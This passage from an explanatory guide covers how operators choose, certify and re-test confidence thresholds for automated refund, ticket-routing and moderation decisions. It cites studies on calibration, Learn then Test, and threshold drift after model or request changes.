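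If nobody has authority to rule, the shop can ask a panel and record every answer. Suppose seven of ten clerks would refund a kettle that the customer had boiled as a test. Comparing the agent's stated confidence that the clause allows a test with the panel's 70% is more informative than marking a refusal as an error, which would hide the disagreement. An agent that is 95% sure sides with the majority but is far too confident. The tester can also check whether the agent escalates the cases that divide the panel most. The panel doesn't have the operator's authority, though, and all ten clerks could share a reading that the manager would reject.

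The last resort is to check only whether the agent's decisions are consistent. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) took this approach to insurance claims because experts disagree, so an answer key would have depended on which experts supplied it. An agent judging kettles, for example, should at least treat identical ones alike, approve a cleaner one whenever it approves a dirtier one, and become more lenient when the stated harm of a false denial rises.

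These checks can reveal errors but can't prove the agent is right. As Helzner notes, an agent can be fully consistent and still disagree with an answer key. An agent that denies a refund for every test-boiled kettle would pass the consistency checks on that clause, even if the manager would refund them all.

### Choosing a threshold and testing it

An operator can avoid the calibration problem by trying several thresholds on cases with known answers and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm. The operator then needs to test that threshold on different cases, because the threshold that does best on one sample usually does so partly by luck, which won't carry over to a new sample.

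Gupta's October 2026 study used 47,837 IT support tickets, each belonging in one of eight queues. A system could route a ticket itself or pass it to a person. The penalty was 0 for a correct route, 1 for a human decision and 5 for a wrong route. Gupta trained a simple statistical classifier on most of the tickets, used 4,784 others to choose its confidence threshold, and tested that threshold once on the remaining 9,567.

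| Threshold for routing | Average cost when choosing | Average cost in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.493 | 0.510 |
| 0.60 (chosen) | 0.461 | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 0.477 | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 0.537 | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 0.654 | 0.673 |

Routing every ticket automatically would have cost 0.763 in the test, so the chosen threshold cut the cost by 38%. Wrong routes fell from 15.3% of tickets to 3.5%, and the system still routed 70.5% of tickets automatically.

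The escalation formula would have given a threshold of 1 − 1/5 = 0.80, which did noticeably worse because the classifier was underconfident. When it rated its chance of being right between 60% and 70%, it was right about 85% of the time, which is above the break-even point of 80%. Choosing the threshold from results made up for this without changing the probabilities. A returns agent that overrates its chance of being right would need a higher threshold than the formula gives.

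The study used illustrative costs and assumed that people always route tickets correctly. Its 0.60 threshold also reflects one classifier's underconfidence, so a shop with a different classifier or different costs might need a different threshold.

### Certifying a limit or declining to deploy

Some operators need a threshold that does more than minimize the expected loss from errors. For example, they may have promised a regulator that no more than 5% of automatic approvals will be wrong. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that can back such a promise with a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses the error limit and the risk it will accept of certifying a threshold that exceeds that limit, say 10%. Before looking at the data, it lists the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient. Starting with the strictest, it calculates the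 probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. If that probability is 10% or less, the threshold passes and the operator tests the next one. It stops at the first failure.

| Approval threshold | Approvals in the sample | Wrong | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 0.9% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 260 | 7 (2.7%) | 5.0% | Pass |
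| 0.70 | 300 | 12 (4.0%) | 26% | Fail |

The shop uses 0.80, the most lenient threshold that passed. It rejects 0.70 even though only 4% of approvals at that threshold were wrong, because a threshold with a true error rate of 5% would do that well about a quarter of the time. If 0.90 had failed too, the method would have certified nothing, and the shop would have to keep sending requests to staff. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities, but it applies only to new requests from the same mix as the sample.

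Messoudi and Mansar's "System One" study, also from October 2026, compared this method with simpler ones on decisions such as whether to allow or block a message. It tested 47 combinations of models and datasets, each with six limits on the share of allowed items that should have been blocked. Trusting the model's probabilities and setting the threshold at the limit broke the limit in 42% of the settings that could be assessed. Choosing the threshold that looked best in the sample broke it in 52%, though usually by less. Learn then Test broke it in 7.8%.

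The drawback was that Learn then Test often couldn't certify any threshold. With a limit of 5%, it found an acceptable one in only 10 of the 47 combinations, and the fallback was to block everything. Better models can reduce this problem. Fine-tuning one small model on examples from the tasks raised the number of settings with a certified threshold from 13 to 31 out of 36. Learn then Test is also sometimes less strict than trusting Jev's probabilities. On one moderation dataset with a 15% limit, it allowed 97% of harmless messages and stayed within the limit, while trusting the probabilities allowed 69%.

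Blocking everything is a reasonable fallback when a false approval is far worse than a false denial. For a returns agent it would be a bad one, since refusing all 1,000 kettle requests costs $216,000. An operator should choose the fallback according to its own costs, and limit both errors if both matter. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to several limits at once. Suppose the shop wants the original agent to deny at most 10% of qualifying requests and approve at most 10% of the others. No threshold can do both, because the one that approves exactly 10% of non-qualifying requests denies 11.4% of qualifying ones. The shop would have to relax a limit or find an agent that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

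### After the model or the policy changes

A threshold applies only to the model on which the operator chose it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that when a model was trained further but kept its old threshold, wrongful rejections rose from 1.7% of cases to about 13%. Choosing a new threshold fixed this, so the training had mainly changed what the model's probabilities meant. A shop that updates its agent should expect to repeat the threshold search, even if the developer reports that the new model is more accurate.

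A change in the requests can have the same effect. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev on English requests so that 95% of its automatic decisions would be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants, and ordinary typing mistakes could cause a threshold to miss such a target even within one language. When the requests changed over time in ways that made the model less accurate, choosing a new threshold in each period met the target most often. Even Learn then Test, which had met its target in all 190 of their main evaluations, missed it in two of six trials on newly collected requests.

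The quickest way to compare two versions of an agent is to run both on the same close calls and look at the decisions that differ. Suppose a shop tests a new version that changes 24 of 400 decisions, turning 20 approvals into denials and 4 denials into approvals. The approval rate falls by four percentage points, which could look like chance. But if the changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The new version is almost certainly stricter, and the shop can read the 20 new denials to see whether they are correct.

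When the policy changes, the answer key has to change too. If the shop rewrites its clause to allow one test boil, an agent that correctly approves a test-boiled kettle will be marked wrong under the old key. The manager should go through the test cases and mark which answers the new wording changes. The test-boiled kettle should now be approved, but the mattress and the kettle with three months of limescale should still be denied. An agent that now approves all three has become more lenient in general rather than just learning the new rule.
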